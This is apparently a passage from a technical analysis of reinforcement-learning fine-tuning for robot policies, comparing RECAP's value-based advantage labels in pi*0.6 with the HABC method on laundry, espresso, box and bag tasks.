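The announcement of *π∗0.6* gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. If the robot grasps it at the wrong angle, the attempt fails later, when the robot can't insert it into the machine.

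Suppose the robot is about to grasp the handle with 3,000 steps to go. It has a 90% chance of success, and a failure counts as −10,000. The value is

V = −0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −3,700.

A second later, the robot has used 50 steps. If a bad grip has cut its chance of success to 50%, the value is −6,475 and the advantage is −2,825. If a good grip has raised the chance to 95%, the value is about −3,300 and the advantage is about +350. The network can mark the bad grasp as a mistake almost a minute before the attempt fails, but only after it has learned from earlier attempts that the bad angle usually leads to failure.

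RECAP's value network gives the robot dense feedback without a hand-written dense reward. The critic in HIL-SERL also turns a binary reward into estimates for every step, but does so by repeatedly updating its own estimates. RECAP's network only predicts how well the robots and people who collected the data would do from a given point in the task. The RECAP paper describes this approach as less optimal than an off-policy critic, but simple and very reliable.

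### How the label improves the policy

The labels work because good actions make up a larger share of the positive examples than of the data as a whole. Suppose the robot gripped the handle straight in 40% of recorded attempts and at an angle in 60%. If 90% of the straight grips and 10% of the angled ones are labeled positive, 86% of the positive examples are straight. A policy that imitates only the positive examples will therefore grip the handle straight 86% of the time, instead of 40%.

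The paper also describes a way to strengthen this effect. If π is the policy without a label and π₊ the policy with a positive one, the robot can choose actions with a probability proportional to

π·(π₊ / π)^β.

Setting β = 1 gives the positive policy, and β = 2 raises the straight grip in the example to 98%. Large values of β can make the robot's movements aggressive, so the main experiments use β = 1.

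The method keeps bad attempts in the training data, which would be harmful in ordinary imitation. But it can only favour actions that are already in that data. The robot finds new ones through the randomness of its policy and through corrections, an approach to exploration that the paper calls relatively naive. The method therefore needs a good starting policy.

On the T-shirts and shorts task, the researchers also tried two other methods of learning from the same robot data. One gave more weight to actions with a high advantage, and the other was a version of PPO. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and improved little, if at all, on the policy trained only on demonstrations. The rewards were the same, so the difference came from how each method used the advantages.

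### Throughput and failures on laundry, boxes and espresso

*π∗0.6* measures throughput in successes per hour. The table compares the results after practice on the robot with those of a policy that had the same pretraining and had also learned from demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | up 50% after two rounds | near its maximum, above 90% |
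| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | more than doubled | failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | more than doubled | failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 s | doubled after two rounds | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

Throughput depends on both reliability and speed:

successes per hour = 3,600 × success rate / average seconds per attempt.

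If failures fell from 20% to 10%, the success rate would rise from 80% to 90%, which would add only an eighth to throughput. To double throughput, the average attempt would also have to become 44% shorter. These percentages are illustrative, but speed probably accounted for much of the gain. That speed is hard to get from imitation, because a policy that copies people also copies their pace.

The announcement says that practice more than doubled the success rate on espresso as well. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's more cautious claim that failures roughly halved. If the success rate more than doubled to about 90%, it started below about 45%, and failures fell by a factor of five or more.

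In a separate test of whether practice could remove one specific mistake, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. It received no corrections or new demonstrations, so the outcome labels were enough to change its behavior. A similar change with a hand-written reward would require a term for the collar's orientation and a way to measure that orientation.

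The robots practiced far more than in most insertion experiments. Each round of box assembly had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. At the ten-minute limit, 960 attempts would take 160 hours of robot time, though many finished sooner. Throughput on the boxes dropped after the first round and doubled only after the second. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the scene, although labeling takes little time compared with a ten-minute attempt.

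### Success and speed in one number

The value network combines the chance of success and the time left in one prediction. In the portafilter example, raising the chance of success by one percentage point increases the value by 70, as does saving 78 steps, or about 1.6 seconds. The value alone doesn't show which of the two improved, and the number of steps equivalent to one percentage point depends on the value given to a failure.

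Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of signal in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. They separate viability, the chance that an attempt can still succeed, from efficiency, how fast it is progressing. They also argue that a binary outcome can't distinguish fast successes from slow ones. This is true of a success label without discounting, but RECAP's reward counts steps. RECAP does merge viability and efficiency, so that part of the criticism applies to it.

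Their method, HABC, trains a separate output for each goal. One predicts the probability of success, p, from both successes and failures. The other predicts the steps left and learns only from successes, because a failed attempt has no number of steps to success. The advantage for viability, A_v, is the change in the log-odds of p. The advantage for efficiency, A_e, is 0 if a step brings success one step closer, as expected, and −1 if it brings no progress. HABC then gives each action from a successful attempt the weight

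g = 1 + tanh((1 − p)·A_v + p·A_e).

The policy learns more from actions with a higher weight when it imitates the data. Suppose a movement raises the log-odds of success by about 0.54 but doesn't reduce the time left to finish the task. When the predicted probability of success is p = 0.2, the movement's weight is 1.23, because avoiding failure matters most. At p = 0.95, its weight is only 0.27, because success is already likely and the movement wasted a step. The policy doesn't imitate its own failed attempts, which only help train the prediction of success.

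HABC also applies an attempt's outcome only to what the policy did after the last human correction, and uses the person's movements as demonstrations. If a person rescues the robot and the attempt succeeds, labelling the whole attempt a success would credit the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Luo and colleagues warned that HIL-SERL can overestimate values when operators repeatedly take over until the task succeeds, and HABC's labelling addresses this problem.

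Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot, starting from π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Each figure comes from 50 tests.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first stage | Best result after more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Packing three items and pulling a drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

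In the first stage, HABC did better than the other methods with the same training budget, though its gain on the drawstring task, from 6 successes to 11, could be luck. The last column isn't an equal comparison because it shows the best version from longer training, which also applied the weights to the corrections. Choosing the best of several versions also tends to make a result look better than it is.

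The efficiency output shortened successful attempts as intended, by 55, 162 and 32 frames on the three tasks compared with a version that predicted only viability. The test is weaker evidence about RECAP, because the version Fang and colleagues used kept or discarded actions according to a threshold and left out the advantage labels, which are central to the original method.

### Pretraining, corrections and the type of reward

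In these experiments, adding a dense reward to a sparse one usually helped or made little difference, while the results from insertion are more mixed. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Reaching for a cube, lifting it and carrying it are large movements that a camera can follow, and getting closer is usually right. In insertion, a plug can be a few millimetres from its seat and still have to back out. A score based on grid squares, or one with an error of 0.26, can guide a hand to a plate but can't show whether a connector is aligned.

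The number of objects also affects which reward is practical. An insertion policy usually handles one part and one socket, so an engineer can measure the distance between them. A shirt has no single position, and every shirt is different. For laundry, a success label at the end of each attempt and a learned value are easier to supply than a distance, although the robot needs hundreds of attempts to learn from them.

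Pretraining probably accounts for a large share of the final success rates. RECAP starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and *π∗0.6* doesn't report results without them. The policies that Chopra and colleagues trained from scratch never finished a task. Lee and colleagues' pretrained policy swept the almonds across the tray in 45% of tests before any practice on the task. Practice with the sparse reward added 25 percentage points, and the dense reward added another 10.

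The effect of corrections is easier to separate from that of the reward. RECAP improved the folding of T-shirts and shorts without corrections, so they can't explain that gain. For the boxes, more than a third of the attempts in each round included corrections, and the results don't show how much they contributed. In the HABC experiments, a policy that only imitated demonstrations and corrections did worse than the starting policy on the pouch and the drawstring. Corrections alone weren't enough on those tasks, although the robot might have done even worse without them.

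None of the experiments with laundry, boxes, espresso or bags included a hand-written dense reward. To measure its value, an engineer would need to start two robots from the same pretrained model, give them the same number of corrections and add the dense term for only one. *DenseReward* came closest to this comparison, using a learned score and 10 tests per policy.
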